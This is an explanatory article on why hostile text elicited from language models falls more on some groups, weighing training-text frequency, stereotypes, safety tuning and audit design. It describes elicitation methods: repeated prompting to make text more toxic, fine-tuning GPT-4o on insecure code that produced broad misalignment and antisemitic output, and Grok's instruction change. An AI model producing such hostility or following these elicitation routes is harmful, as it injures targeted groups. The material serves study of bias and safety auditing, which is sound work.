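# Why hostile output from language models falls on some groups more than others

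## What is being measured when a model turns hostile

Elicited hostility is hateful or threatening text about a group of people that a large language model produces under pressure, after retraining or after a change to its instructions. The term excludes what the model writes in ordinary use. A large language model is a program that writes by predicting one word after another, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok run on such models. Researchers study elicited hostility through audits, systematic tests of a model's outputs across a stated list of groups. The target group is the group that a hostile output attacks. Some groups are attacked more than others. Jews, Muslims, Black people and women recur as targets in several audits, and disabled people have the least protection in one.

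Researchers disagree about why hostile output falls on some groups more than others. Some point to how often the training text mentions a group, others to how the text portrays it. Other explanations concern the character a model adopts, the groups that safety training covers, and how auditors took their measurements. Weighing these explanations requires knowing something about how a model produces or withholds hateful text, and which measure an audit reports, since several measures have similar names.

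### Pretraining, safety tuning and filters

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads a very large body of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Modern collections of training text contain trillions of tokens, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Most of this text comes from the web. Crawled web pages make up 85.3% of Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens, according to the introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026).

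A trained language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. In Barolo's example, a model given the text "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The model reproduces common patterns from its training text often and rare ones rarely. It can therefore produce hostile sentences about Muslims or women even if nobody wrote a rule against these groups.

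Before pretraining, developers try to remove hate speech using software that detects toxic text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the results as mixed and note that these filters can also discard harmless writing in dialects such as African American English.

A freshly pretrained model does little more than continue text. Further training on sample answers teaches it to follow instructions. Preference tuning comes next: people or a stronger model compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety tuning is the part of this later training that teaches a model to decline or avoid harmful output. It is uncertain how deeply safety tuning changes the model. Van Duijn and colleagues leave open whether a model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, with later training only providing a good way to access it.

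Many commercial systems add a filter, a program separate from the model that scores text for harm and blocks it above a threshold. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park et al., 2026) compared filters on the user's message, on the model's answer and on both. In its main test, the threshold for the Microsoft service was "medium" severity. A blocked answer can look much like a refusal to the user, but a refusal comes from the model's training, whereas the operator can loosen or remove a filter without changing the model.

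### How researchers elicit hostility

*Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues, 2024) tested PaLM 2, an older Google model, by repeatedly asking it to make a text more toxic. Each run started with a short sentence about a group, and each later request used the model's previous answer. The model could bring in other groups. A run ended when the safety filter blocked a step or the text repeated itself. The researchers set the filter to its weakest level, which should still have blocked anything it rated highly unsafe. The study covered 1,266 religious, national and ethnic groups, with two opening sentences for each group and 30 settings of the randomness controls, for a total of 75,960 runs. About 93% of the runs produced at least one toxic rewrite, and the average run produced 5.1.

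Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes and no comments. The retrained model then gave harmful or unethical answers to a set of harmless questions 20% of the time, against 0% before, and some of its answers praised Nazi ideology. This is called emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is retrained on a narrow flawed task. The 20% covers every sort of bad answer, including claims that AI should enslave humanity, so it is not a rate of hatred towards any particular group. Betley and colleagues also distinguish their models from models retrained to stop refusing, which comply with harmful requests but do not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models typically still refused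 explicit harmful requests, so an audit that counted only refusals would have found little wrong with them.

A change to a model's instructions can make it hostile without any retraining. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes on the social network X. The company blamed a system update that was live for 16 hours, as Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. It said new instructions had led the chatbot to follow the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The company's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reproduces, attributes the fault to upstream code that restored discarded instructions. Incidents like this provide examples of hostile output but cannot show how often it targets each group,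 because the users who provoke them do not test a fixed list of groups.

### Target share, hostility rate and refusal rate

Target share is the fraction of all hostile outputs that attack a given group when the model is free to choose whom to attack. Repeated pressure can reveal it, since the model may attack groups that the researcher never mentioned. PaLM 2 often attacked women and immigrants, although no run began with either group. A single output can attack two groups, so target shares may add up to more than 100%.

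The hostility rate is the fraction of outputs about a group that are hostile when the prompt names that group. The auditor picks the group, so one that the model would rarely mention unprompted gets as many trials as any other.

Refusal rate is the fraction of requests about a group that the model declines. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, measured it by inserting the names of 41 groups into 800 templates for harmful requests. This produced 32,800 prompts, with versions of the same request differing only in the group named. They sorted the responses into refusals, partial refusals and compliance, and divided each count by the total. A partial refusal supplies the requested text but adds a disclaimer or an ethical caution. Auditors may disagree about whether to count such a response as hostile, in which case they will report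 different hostility rates for identical responses.

A model's refusal rate is not a reliable measure of how well it protects people from harmful output. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, for example because it mentions a group by name, and harmful compliance, which means producing the harmful text a request asks for. The study covered 21 models whose weights are public. Judge models, which are language models or classifiers that label another model's outputs, marked each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Across the 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.032, which is practically none. On one set of test prompts, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless requests and complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones, while the figures for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B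 were 0.80% and 0.16%. Because this correlation compares models rather than groups, an audit has to measure separately whether the groups that attract the most refusals also suffer the least harm.

Blocking can vary widely with the kind of group. Dutta and colleagues found that PaLM 2's filter stopped 23.8% of opening requests about religious groups, 10.75% of those about nationalities and 5.41% of those about ethnic groups. These percentages resemble refusal rates and do not show which groups the model attacked once a run was under way.

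The comparison between groups also depends on the denominator. Hu and colleagues define two rates that both count the harmful responses that reach the user. One divides by all requests, the other only by the responses shown. Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests about each of two groups. For the first group, it blocks 900 requests and shows 100 answers, 20 of them hateful. For the second, it blocks 100 and shows 900 answers, 90 of them hateful. The first group has a lower rate per request (2% against 9%) but a higher rate per answer shown (20% against 10%). Hu and colleagues prefer to divide by all requests, because a system can improve the rate per answer shown just by blocking more.

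### A simple accounting

A short product helps to keep these quantities apart. Let *f* be the number of times the training text mentions a group. Let *h* be the share of those mentions that are hostile, also called the group's stereotype density (the wider term takes in stereotyped content too). Let *s* be the chance that hostile output gets past safety tuning, and past the filter if there is one. The group's expected hostile output is then proportional to *f* × *h* × *s*, and its target share is

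*f* × *h* × *s* for that group ÷ the sum of *f* × *h* × *s* over all groups.

When the prompt names the group, *f* drops out and the hostility rate is roughly *h* × *s*, if refusals count as harmless. In a test where every prompt requests hate, the refusal rate is roughly 1 − *s*. The product is a way to organise arguments, not a tested model of how language models behave.

Take three invented groups.

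| Group | Mentions (*f*) | Hostile share (*h*) | Hostile mentions | Target share, no safety tuning | Pass rate (*s*) | Target share, with safety tuning | Hostility rate, with safety tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 55% | 50% | 84% | 0.25% |
| B | 100,000 | 4% | 4,000 | 44% | 10% | 13% | 0.4% |
| C | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 1% | 90% | 3% | 0.9% |

Without safety tuning, no hostile output is blocked, and each group's share of the attacks follows its number of hostile mentions. A receives 55% of the attacks, mainly because people write about A so much. But when a prompt names each group in turn, the hostility rate is 4% for B and 0.5% for A. Two auditors could therefore correctly name different groups as the worst affected, A by share of attacks and B by hostility rate.

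If safety tuning then lets through half of the hostile output about A, a tenth of that about B and nine tenths of that about C, the amounts fall to 2,500, 400 and 90. A's share of the attacks rises to 84%, even though attacks on A have halved, because attacks on B have fallen by much more. C still accounts for only 3% of the attacks and would barely register in a free-choice audit. In an audit that names each group, however, C now has the highest hostility rate, more than three times A's.

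Real models depart from this arithmetic partly because of temperature, the setting that controls how a model picks from its list of probabilities. Barolo explains that a low temperature amplifies the likely words and suppresses the unlikely ones, while a high temperature reduces the differences between them. If the choice of victim came down to a single word, a temperature of 0.5 would turn shares of 55%, 44% and 1% into about 61%, 39% and 0.02%. At a temperature of zero, which Al Hasan and Biswas used throughout, the model would pick A every time. Training can distort the proportions too. Van Duijn and colleagues write that in early models it tended to amplify extreme texts and crowd out moderate views.

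The three factors are also not independent. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran sentences from the web through four filters of the kind developers use before pretraining and three that guard finished models. They compared flag rates among sentences that at least one pretraining filter had caught. A blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of mentions of transgender people and 48.5% of mentions of people who are not transgender. Llama-Guard, which Meta built for finished models, flagged 38.1% and 21.5%. The same group may therefore lose text before pretraining, which lowers *f*, and face more blocking afterwards, which lowers *s*. In a sample of 500 sentences, two human annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the pretraining filters flagged.

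Such filters also change *h*. Stranisci and colleagues found that these filters often miss explicit hate speech. If a filter deleted half of B's harmless mentions and none of its hostile ones, B would keep 48,000 harmless mentions and 4,000 hostile ones. Its *h* would rise from 4% to 7.7%, while its target share would stay the same.

### Which explanation stresses which factor

If frequency explains the unevenness, *f* matters most. The model attacks the groups that its training text mentions most, and much of the unevenness should vanish once prompts name every group equally often. If inherited stereotypes explain it, *h* matters most, and the gaps should remain when prompts name the groups. If gaps in safety tuning explain it, the differences come mainly from *s* and from the labelled examples that taught the model what to decline.

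The idea that a model adopts a hateful character is harder to classify, because it concerns *f* and *h* in the writing of hateful people rather than in the training text as a whole. These people may write obsessively about a group that most authors seldom mention. If a model takes on their voice, the product should be calculated with values from their writing rather than averages over all the training text.

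An audit's scores depend on how it measures a model's output as well as on the output itself, and the product does not include measurement. An auditor decides which groups to list and how to word the prompts, and a judge model may detect hatred of one group more readily than hatred of another. Two groups with identical values of *f*, *h* and *s* could therefore receive different scores.

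## Which groups the audits found to be targeted

An audit can let a model choose its targets, name a group in every question, or measure which groups the model associates with hostile sentences without asking it to write any. Jews rank near the top under all three methods. The rankings of Muslims, Black people and white people vary much more, and some groups that rank high in one audit are missing from another.

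### Free choice: PaLM 2 and nine other models

The audit of PaLM 2 by Dutta and colleagues comes closest to measuring target share. It started with 1,266 groups: 1,023 ethnic groups, 193 nationalities and 50 religions. The researchers had PaLM 2 generate the list of religions. Each group had one mildly favourable and one mildly unfavourable opening sentence, and neither mentioned violence. The first rewrite always attacked the group in the opening sentence. Later rewrites either sharpened that attack or added new targets, and the added targets show which groups the model attacked when the opening sentence had not named them.

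The ten groups attacked most often relative to the number of rewrites were, in no particular order, Jews, women, Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people, Asians, immigrants, Chinese people, feminists and liberals. Five of them (women, LGBTQ people, immigrants, feminists and liberals) did not appear in any opening sentence. Disabled people were also frequent victims, often in texts that called them a burden on society, but they were not in the top ten.

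The opening sentences do not explain how often the model attacked Jews either. Each starting group appeared in the opening sentence of 60 of the 75,960 runs. If the model attacked a group in every rewrite of those 60 runs and in no others, that group would appear in about 0.08% of all rewrites. The starting list may matter more for broad categories such as Asians and Black people, because about half of the world's countries are in Africa or Asia, and a text that begins with one African or Asian people can easily become an attack on the wider category.

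PaLM 2's filter was strictest about religions, and runs that began with a religion were shorter, averaging 3.53 toxic rewrites compared with 5.01 for nationalities and 5.21 for ethnic groups. Yet Jews and Muslims were among the most frequent targets, so most of the attacks on them must have come in runs that started with a different group. A filter that reacts strongly when a request names a group therefore gives that group limited protection, because the model can still introduce the group two or three steps later.

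Dutta and colleagues point out that a long run may mean either that the filter missed hateful text or that the text stayed mild enough to pass. The run length of 5.21 for ethnic groups is therefore weak evidence that the model wrote worse things about them.

Much of the text was violent. To gauge how often it called for action, the researchers counted words of obligation such as "should" and "must", which appeared in 65% of PaLM 2's rewrites. "Exterminated" often followed them. In six other models, the share ranged from 20% for Alpaca to 73% for Mistral. The measure is crude, since a disclaimer urging tolerance will also contain "should". PaLM 2's filter rated none of the rewrites as highly unsafe, but the design guarantees that result, because a high rating ended the run. The more informative result is that the filter classed just over 20% of the rewrites as dangerous.

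Some hostile text carried a disclaimer or attributed the hatred to someone else. Dutta and colleagues examined 300 rewrites containing words such as "killed" or "gassed", 100 for each kind of starting group. About 80% had no disclaimer, 15% had one, and 4% described one group as saying horrific things about another. That last kind complicates any count of victims, because if a text accuses a religious group of hating women, an auditor could record an attack on the religious group, on women, or on both.

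The researchers also checked whether their instructions had produced the pattern. The instructions had allowed PaLM 2 to add new groups, which could partly explain why it did. Without that permission, the model added fewer groups but still sometimes attacked people nobody had mentioned. The researchers report similar text from ten reworded instructions and from opening stereotypes taken from another dataset, but they give no new ranking of victims. The checks therefore support the finding that PaLM 2 readily produced hatred and widened its attacks, but they are weaker evidence that the same ten groups would top the list under different instructions.

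Nine other models, all with public weights, also produced hateful text under this method. They included Mistral 7B, Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 7B. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted it, so there was no hostile text from which to calculate the share aimed at each group.

The models that complied produced different kinds of attack on Jews and Black people. The antisemitic text mostly called for expulsion or killing, while the racist text focused on inferiority, laziness and violence, and called for segregation. Dutta and colleagues collected 10,484 rewrites that mentioned the Holocaust and used Mistral to judge whether they misrepresented it, for instance by denying it or blaming Jews for it. Mistral classified 94.9% of them as misrepresentations. It was also one of the models under test, but its labels agreed with a manual check of 200 rewrites.

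The researchers then compared how often five slurs appeared in the output of PaLM 2, Mistral and Tulu. The slur against Black people ranked about equally high in all three, while the ranks of the slurs against Jews, gay men, lesbians and transgender people varied from model to model. Jews can be a frequent target of a model's output even when it seldom contains the best-known slur against them, so an audit that searched only for slurs would underestimate the hostility.

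After Grok's praise of Hitler made headlines, Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh, one of the audit's researchers, told CNN that Jews were "one of the top three groups that the LLMs actually go after". The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism* reported the remark and his observation that the model often attacked Jewish people when the initial prompt had not included them. His remarks fit the list of ten, but they concern old models. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that they tested an early version of PaLM 2 and that Google strengthened its safeguards after they reported the problem. The audit is best read as a record of whom those models attacked under weak filtering, since it cannot show how often a current chatbot would do the same.

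### Named groups: the retrained GPT-4o

In June 2025, AE Studio, a company that sells AI alignment services (help making AI systems behave as intended), reported a different kind of test. *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal opinion article by the company's research director and chief executive (Berg and Rosenblatt, 2025), describes retraining GPT-4o on a small amount of code with security flaws, which took 20 minutes and $10 of credits. The test followed the approach of Betley and colleagues and added a comparison between groups.

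The company asked more than 10,000 neutral, open-ended questions about the future the model would prefer for various groups. Before retraining, GPT-4o's answers were uniformly positive. Afterwards, some answers were still helpful and some were refusals, but others described a world without Jews or wished for the end of white people. Because each question named a group, the results are closer to hostility rates than to target shares.

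Berg and Rosenblatt report that Jews drew extremely hostile answers most often. Such answers about Jews were almost five times as common as negative answers about Black people. Questions about Arabs led to hostile content 10% of the time, and questions about Muslims 7%. For Hispanics, Black people, Buddhists and Christians, the model made hateful statements in less than 5% of responses about each group. Questions about white people, however, produced the most concerning outputs overall.

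The comparison of Jews with Black people is between extremely hostile answers about Jews and merely negative answers about Black people. The effect of this mismatch is easier to see with invented counts for 1,000 answers about each of the three groups, chosen to agree with what the article reports.

| Group named in the question | Concerning or negative answers | Extremely hostile answers |
|---|---|---|
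| White people | 300 | 90 |
| Jews | 220 | 180 |
| Black people | 40 | 10 |

The model in this example produces many mildly objectionable answers about white people and fewer but far more vicious answers about Jews. An auditor can therefore correctly rank white people as the most targeted group by counting every concerning answer, or Jews by counting only extreme ones.

The published ratio corresponds to 180 divided by 40, or 4.5, and compares extremely hostile answers about Jews with negative answers about Black people. Comparing negative answers for both groups gives 5.5, and comparing extremely hostile answers for both gives 18. As long as every extremely hostile answer also counts as negative, the mixed ratio cannot exceed either matched ratio. AE Studio's choice therefore makes the gap between the two groups look smaller, if anything. Futurism's *This Machine Hates* described the result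 as showing hatred of Jewish people some five times more often than of Black people. That wording omits the difference in severity but probably does not overstate the gap.

The result for white people also combines two kinds of answer. Some expressed hatred of white people, and others were white-supremacist fantasies, such as a world in which only white babies are born. The second kind favours white people and targets everyone else. If half of the 300 concerning answers in the example were supremacist, only 150 would be hostile to white people, and Jews, with 220, would then have the highest count at both levels of severity. AE Studio's figure therefore shows that questions about white people often led to disturbing text, but not that white people were its main targets.

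Berg and Rosenblatt do not say how many questions they asked about each group, so the precision of their percentages is unclear. If the company divided 10,000 questions evenly among ten groups, each of the lower rates would have a margin of error of about two percentage points or less. The gap between Arabs and Muslims would then probably be more than chance, and the five-fold difference would certainly be. Berg and Rosenblatt also do not define "extremely hostile" or explain whether "negative", "hostile", "hateful" and "concerning" refer to the same category. They write that the patterns held across thousands of trials, but this concerns repeated questioning, not repeated retraining. A separate retraining run might produce a model with a somewhat different pattern of hostility, and the article does not mention repeating that step.

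The results appeared in an opinion article and on the company's website. The article also argues for investment in new alignment methods, a field in which the company has a commercial interest. The ranking of groups therefore has less support than one with published data and labels would have. This is no reason to dismiss the figures, especially since the broader effect of insecure code matches what Betley and colleagues found.

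Later coverage can make that support look wider than it is. The Jerusalem Post reported on a review of antisemitism in AI by Julia Senkfor of the American Security Fund. The review cites the AE Studio test and its finding that the model targeted Jews most. The newspaper's account leaves out the result for white people. It describes the same experiment and adds no new measurement.

### Associations in models that refuse

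Many newer models decline to write hateful text under simple pressure, so a free-choice audit has no hateful text to count. In *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?*, Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) instead examined the probabilities inside five models with public weights: Mistral 7B, Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Gemma 2. Only Mistral complied with the repeated requests used in the earlier audit. When asked directly for a group to complete a hostile sentence, Mistral supplied one, Llama 3 repeated the prompt and Gemma 2 returned an empty answer.

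Their method starts with a hostile sentence from which the researchers have removed the group's name. It then measures how much each descriptive word raises the probability of each group's name in the gap. The measure is the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit from cooperative game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average increase it causes across every order in which the descriptive words could be added.

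Suppose a sentence has two descriptive words. A model gives a group's name a probability of 5% when both words are hidden, 15% when only the first is visible, 10% when only the second is visible, and 30% when both are visible. The first word adds 10 points if it is revealed first and 20 if it is revealed second, so its value is the average, 15. The second word adds 5 or 15, so its value is 10. The two values add up to the full rise of 25 points, and the average per word is 12.5 points, or 0.125.

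The researchers compute this average, *a*, for every group on the list and turn the results into scores that add up to one:

score of a group = exp(*a*) for that group ÷ the sum of exp(*a*) over all groups.

They then average the scores over all sentences. A model with no preference would give each of ten groups a score of 10%.

The scores show which groups a model links most strongly to a hostile sentence that somebody else has written. They add up to one across all groups, as target shares do, but the model writes no hostile text, so they are not target shares, hostility rates or refusal rates. In the product of *f*, *h* and *s*, they are closest to *h*, the hostile share of a group's mentions, although the same words may also raise the score of a very common name more than that of a rare one.

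The main comparison used 100 sentences that models had produced in the earlier audit, ten about each of ten groups. Jews had one of the three highest scores in four of the five models. Mistral and Gemma 2 showed substantial antisemitic bias, and Llama 2 and Gemma 2 showed considerable bias against Muslims. Both biases rose sharply from Gemma to Gemma 2. Llama 3, however, improved on Llama 2 and had the most even scores of all five models.

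Llama 2's result helps fill a gap in the earlier audit. The model had resisted repeated requests for toxic text, so a count of its hostile outputs would have suggested that it posed little risk to Muslims, but the associations were still there. Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that refusals can hide a bias that would appear if someone bypassed the safety tuning. Their experiment establishes the hidden association, but they did not bypass the safety tuning of Llama 2 or Gemma 2 to test whether the models would then target the same groups.

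The ranking of groups also differed between models. The rankings for Llama 2 and Llama 3 were similar, but groups that ranked high for Llama 2 tended to rank low for Gemma. Llama 2 had a considerably higher score for Muslims than Gemma did, though the two were about equally uneven overall. Such reversals would be surprising if every model had learned the same prejudices in the same proportions from the web.

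One reason to be careful with this audit is its choice of groups. Eight of the ten (Jews, Muslims, Black people, women, LGBTQ people, immigrants, Mexicans and Asians) are the groups that Mistral had attacked most under repeated requests. The researchers added men and white people for contrast. The top three therefore come from a list made up mostly of groups that one model was already known to attack often. No other group could appear in the results, even if Gemma 2 associated it with every insult in the test.

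The high ranking of Jews is unlikely to be due to chance, though chance can't be ruled out. If each model ranked the ten groups at random, a given group would reach the top three in at least four of five models about 3% of the time. The true probability is higher because models from one family share data and methods, so the five models are not independent tests.

The scoring also compresses differences between groups. In the example above, if the words had no effect on the other nine groups, the group that rose from 5% to 30% would score 11.2% and the others 9.9% each. The paper limits the averages to values between 0 and 1, so no group among ten can score above about 23%. Small differences in score may reflect large differences in probability, so the ranks are easier to interpret than the gaps between scores.

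Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues provide a formula for the sampling error. With 100 sentences and ten groups, it guarantees at 95% confidence only that each score is within 17 percentage points of its true value, a margin larger than a typical group's score. This is a worst case, and the real errors are probably far smaller. But the formula assumes the sentences are a random sample, and the researchers chose these 100 by hand to cover a range of themes.

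The audit's score also measures association, which is broader than hostility. To test the method, the researchers used the word "Holocaust" with Llama 3 and found that the model associated it more strongly with Jews than with Muslims, Mexicans, Black people or Christians, which is historically correct. Some of the hostile sentences in the audit call for violence or deportation, and a model may link such a sentence to Jews because its training text describes their persecution. The score cannot distinguish this knowledge from a tendency to repeat the threat. The problem is smaller for sentences about greed or secret control, but even there a model might have learned the link from texts that condemn the stereotype.

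### Other lists of groups

Which groups rank as most targeted depends on which groups the auditor includes. Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues ran a second comparison with 20 groups, among them poor people, disabled people, Indigenous people, lesbians, transgender people and conservatives. Eighteen of the 20 were the groups targeted most often in Social Bias Frames, an existing dataset of stereotypes. The dataset covers groups very unevenly, with 8,256 entries about Black people alone, so the researchers took 50 stereotypes for each of the 18 groups to keep those with more entries from dominating the test.

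The five models kept the same order from most to least uneven when tested with the longer list of sentences. This makes it less likely that the comparison between models depends on one choice of sentences. It does not show which groups would rank highest, since two models can be equally uneven even if their hostile output falls on different groups.

Dutta and colleagues also tested groups well outside the usual categories, naming Democrats, Republicans, vegans and climate activists in the opening sentence. PaLM 2 attacked each of them, sometimes with calls for imprisonment, and its filter did not rate the examples they give as highly unsafe. Together with the high success rate across the 1,266 original groups, these runs suggest that PaLM 2 would abuse almost anyone when prompted to. It was selective mainly in which groups it brought in without being prompted. It readily attacked vegans when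 they were named, but they were not among the ten groups it attacked most, which included Jews and women.

People with mental illness were also missing from the original list. *Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (Magu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks on them in text generated by language models. Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the text from the earlier audit attacks disadvantaged groups beyond those on its starting list. Such groups may have too small a target share to appear in a ranking of the ten most frequent victims, even if the attacks on them are severe. An auditor who never searches for words about mental illness will record no attacks on people who have it.

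Some tests concern only one group. Senkfor's review, according to The Jerusalem Post, includes a test in which GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama rated their agreement with 86 statements about Jews and Israel. All four gave some worrying answers, with Llama the worst. All except GPT showed more bias on conspiracy theories about Jews than on other conspiracy theories. This comparison is useful because a model might agree with conspiracy theories in general. But the test measured agreement with statements in ordinary questioning and did not elicit hostile text. It also had no matching statements about Muslims, women or Black people, so it cannot show whether the models are more biased against Jews than against those groups.

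### What recurs and what does not

Seven of the eight groups that Mistral's output attacked most are also among the ten on PaLM 2's list. The table shows these two free-choice lists beside the results for the retrained GPT-4o, where each question named the group.

| Group | PaLM 2: ten most attacked | Mistral: eight most attacked | Retrained GPT-4o, group named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | yes | yes | most extreme hostility of any group |
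| Muslims | yes | yes | hostile content in 7% of cases |
| Black people | yes | yes | hateful statements in under 5% |
| Women | yes | yes | no figure |
| LGBTQ people | yes | yes | no figure |
| Immigrants | yes | yes | no figure |
| Asians | yes | yes | no figure |
| Mexicans | no | yes | no figure (Hispanics under 5%) |
| Chinese people, feminists, liberals | yes | no | no figure |
| Arabs | no | no | hostile content in 10% of cases |
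| White people | no | no | most concerning outputs overall |

Jews are the only group that ranks high in every column, and the association scores are consistent with this. This is the firmest result because it holds when models select the targets, when a question names the group, and when nobody asks for hostile text. However, two of the audits are closely related. They share researchers, and the later one took its main group list from Mistral's attacks and 100 of its sentences from the earlier audit's output. AE Studio's test is separate from both but has the least published detail.

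Muslims were targeted nearly as widely, but the degree of hostility varied more. They were among the main targets of hostile output from PaLM 2 and Mistral, and had high association scores in Llama 2 and Gemma 2. The retrained GPT-4o produced more hostility toward them than toward Christians or Buddhists, but less than toward Arabs.

The ranking of Black people among the targets varied much more between audits. PaLM 2 and Mistral often produced attacks on them, and the slur against them was common in the output of all three models for which the researchers counted slurs. Yet the retrained GPT-4o produced hateful statements about them in fewer than one answer in twenty. A high target share can go with a low hostility rate, but the audits don't show whether this explains the difference. The audits also tested different models, and AE Studio retrained its model whereas Dutta and colleagues applied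 pressure in conversation. Either difference could have lowered Black people's ranking.

Women and LGBTQ people appear in both free-choice lists, but AE Studio's article gives no hostility rate for them. White people are in neither list but lead one count in the AE Studio test, partly because that count includes text that glorifies them.

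## The view that frequency in the training text decides

The simplest explanation for the pattern is that hostile output falls most often on the groups people write about most. A model learns which words are common and which go together. When it generates a hostile sentence, it tends to name a group that occurred often in its training text. This can happen even if the text is no more hostile to that group than to others.

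### From counts to probabilities

Before writing a token, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could write. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a hostile opening occurs 100 times in the training text, and the next word is the name of group A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times. Training gives the model a penalty of −log *p* each time, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the name that followed. If the model's probabilities for the three names are *a*, *b* and *c*, the total penalty is

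−(60 log *a* + 30 log *b* + 10 log *c*).

When the three probabilities add up to one, this total penalty is lowest at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the proportions in the text. With natural logarithms, it is then 89.8, compared with 109.9 for a model that gives each name an equal chance. Training therefore pushes the probabilities towards the proportions in the text.

Most openings given to a model do not appear in its training text, so it has no exact counts to reproduce. It has to rely on similar openings, and where these give little guidance, the best guess depends on how common each name is overall. A group with a million mentions is then much more likely to be named than one with ten thousand, even if the text about both is equally hostile.

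Repeated rewriting, as in the PaLM 2 audit, may increase that advantage. A common name is more likely to appear early in a run, and it can then remain the target in later rewrites.

### Where counts predict behaviour

Few developers publish their training text, which makes the explanation hard to test. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They searched 7.4 trillion tokens for the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products. They then asked two OLMo models which of two names was more popular, over many pairs, and turned each model's answers into a ranking. The larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.795 with the number of mentions.

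The choice of names inflates this correlation. For each type of name, the researchers started with 5,000 and kept only the 200 rarest and the 200 most common. A model that could tell the common names from the rare ones, but guessed at the order within each half, would score 0.75. The correlation was 0.509 among the common names alone and 0.308 among the rare ones. The groups on PaLM 2's list are all well known, so 0.509 is the better guide to how closely a model might follow counts when choosing between them. This is still only an analogy, because judging a name's popularity is different from attacking a group.

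Research on disease comes closer to hostility because it examines how models link groups with something undesirable. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial, ethnic and gender groups in The Pile, a large public collection of English text. It then measured the probability that various models assigned to sentences stating that a disease was common in a group. Some of these models had been trained only on The Pile. The probabilities followed the counts, regardless of model size, but often did not match the real rates of disease in the United States. This is good evidence that models reproduce patterns in their training text even when those patterns are wrong.

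Chen and colleagues, however, counted how often a group appeared near a disease, not how often it appeared overall. A model could strongly associate a rarely mentioned group with a disease if most of the group's few mentions concerned that disease. The equivalent for hatred would be the number of hostile mentions (*f* × *h* in the earlier accounting) rather than the number of all mentions (*f*).

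Even counts of this kind do not always predict what a model writes. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) compared a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens with the patients GPT-4 described when asked to invent cases of 18 diseases. In the collection, 45.7% of the racial and ethnic terms near disease names referred to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population. GPT-4 exaggerated this overrepresentation further, especially for hypertension, HIV/AIDS and lupus. Frequency can explain this, because a model that usually picks the most likely option can turn a small lead in the counts into a large one in its output.

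The tuberculosis results are harder to explain by frequency. Hansen and colleagues found that the text they searched mentioned Hispanic people near the disease less often than their real share of cases would suggest, but GPT-4 over-represented them. They suggest that the model may have linked ethnicity to illness through another idea, such as poverty, or learned a strong association from a small amount of text. They describe their results as mixed on whether frequency is the main cause. The comparison assumes that GPT-4's undisclosed training text resembles the collection they searched.

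### Nationalities

In *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote less positively about the least-known nationalities, which should have fared best if frequent mention attracted hostility. They generated 100 stories about each of 193 nationalities and used software to score the sentiment from −1 to +1. The average was 0.495 for the countries with the most internet users and 0.176 for those with the fewest. Sentiment correlated with the number of internet users at 0.818 and with national income at 0.935.

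These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Correlating the paper's group averages with the order of the groups gives almost the same two figures, which suggests that the correlations were calculated from four or five averages rather than from 193 countries. The averages are also hard to reconcile with the scores for single countries, since the paper lists France as the most positive country at 0.375, but the top group averages 0.495. The number of internet users is also only a rough proxy for how often English text mentions a country. Income predicted sentiment better, perhaps because news about poor countries is more often about war and hunger. Newer models produce friendlier text about foreigners. Zhu, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Quite Good, but Not Enough*, found that ChatGPT's texts about 195 countries seemed friendly but still reflected nationality bias.

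In *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*, Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023) counted how often 30 nationalities and ethnic groups were mentioned in the training text of BERT, an early Google model that fills gaps in sentences. They collected every sentence that named one of the groups, hid the name, and had a classifier rate how positive the rest of the sentence was. To measure BERT's own bias, they put each name into neutral sentences and recorded how much it raised or lowered the sentiment that a second classifier detected in BERT's internal representation.

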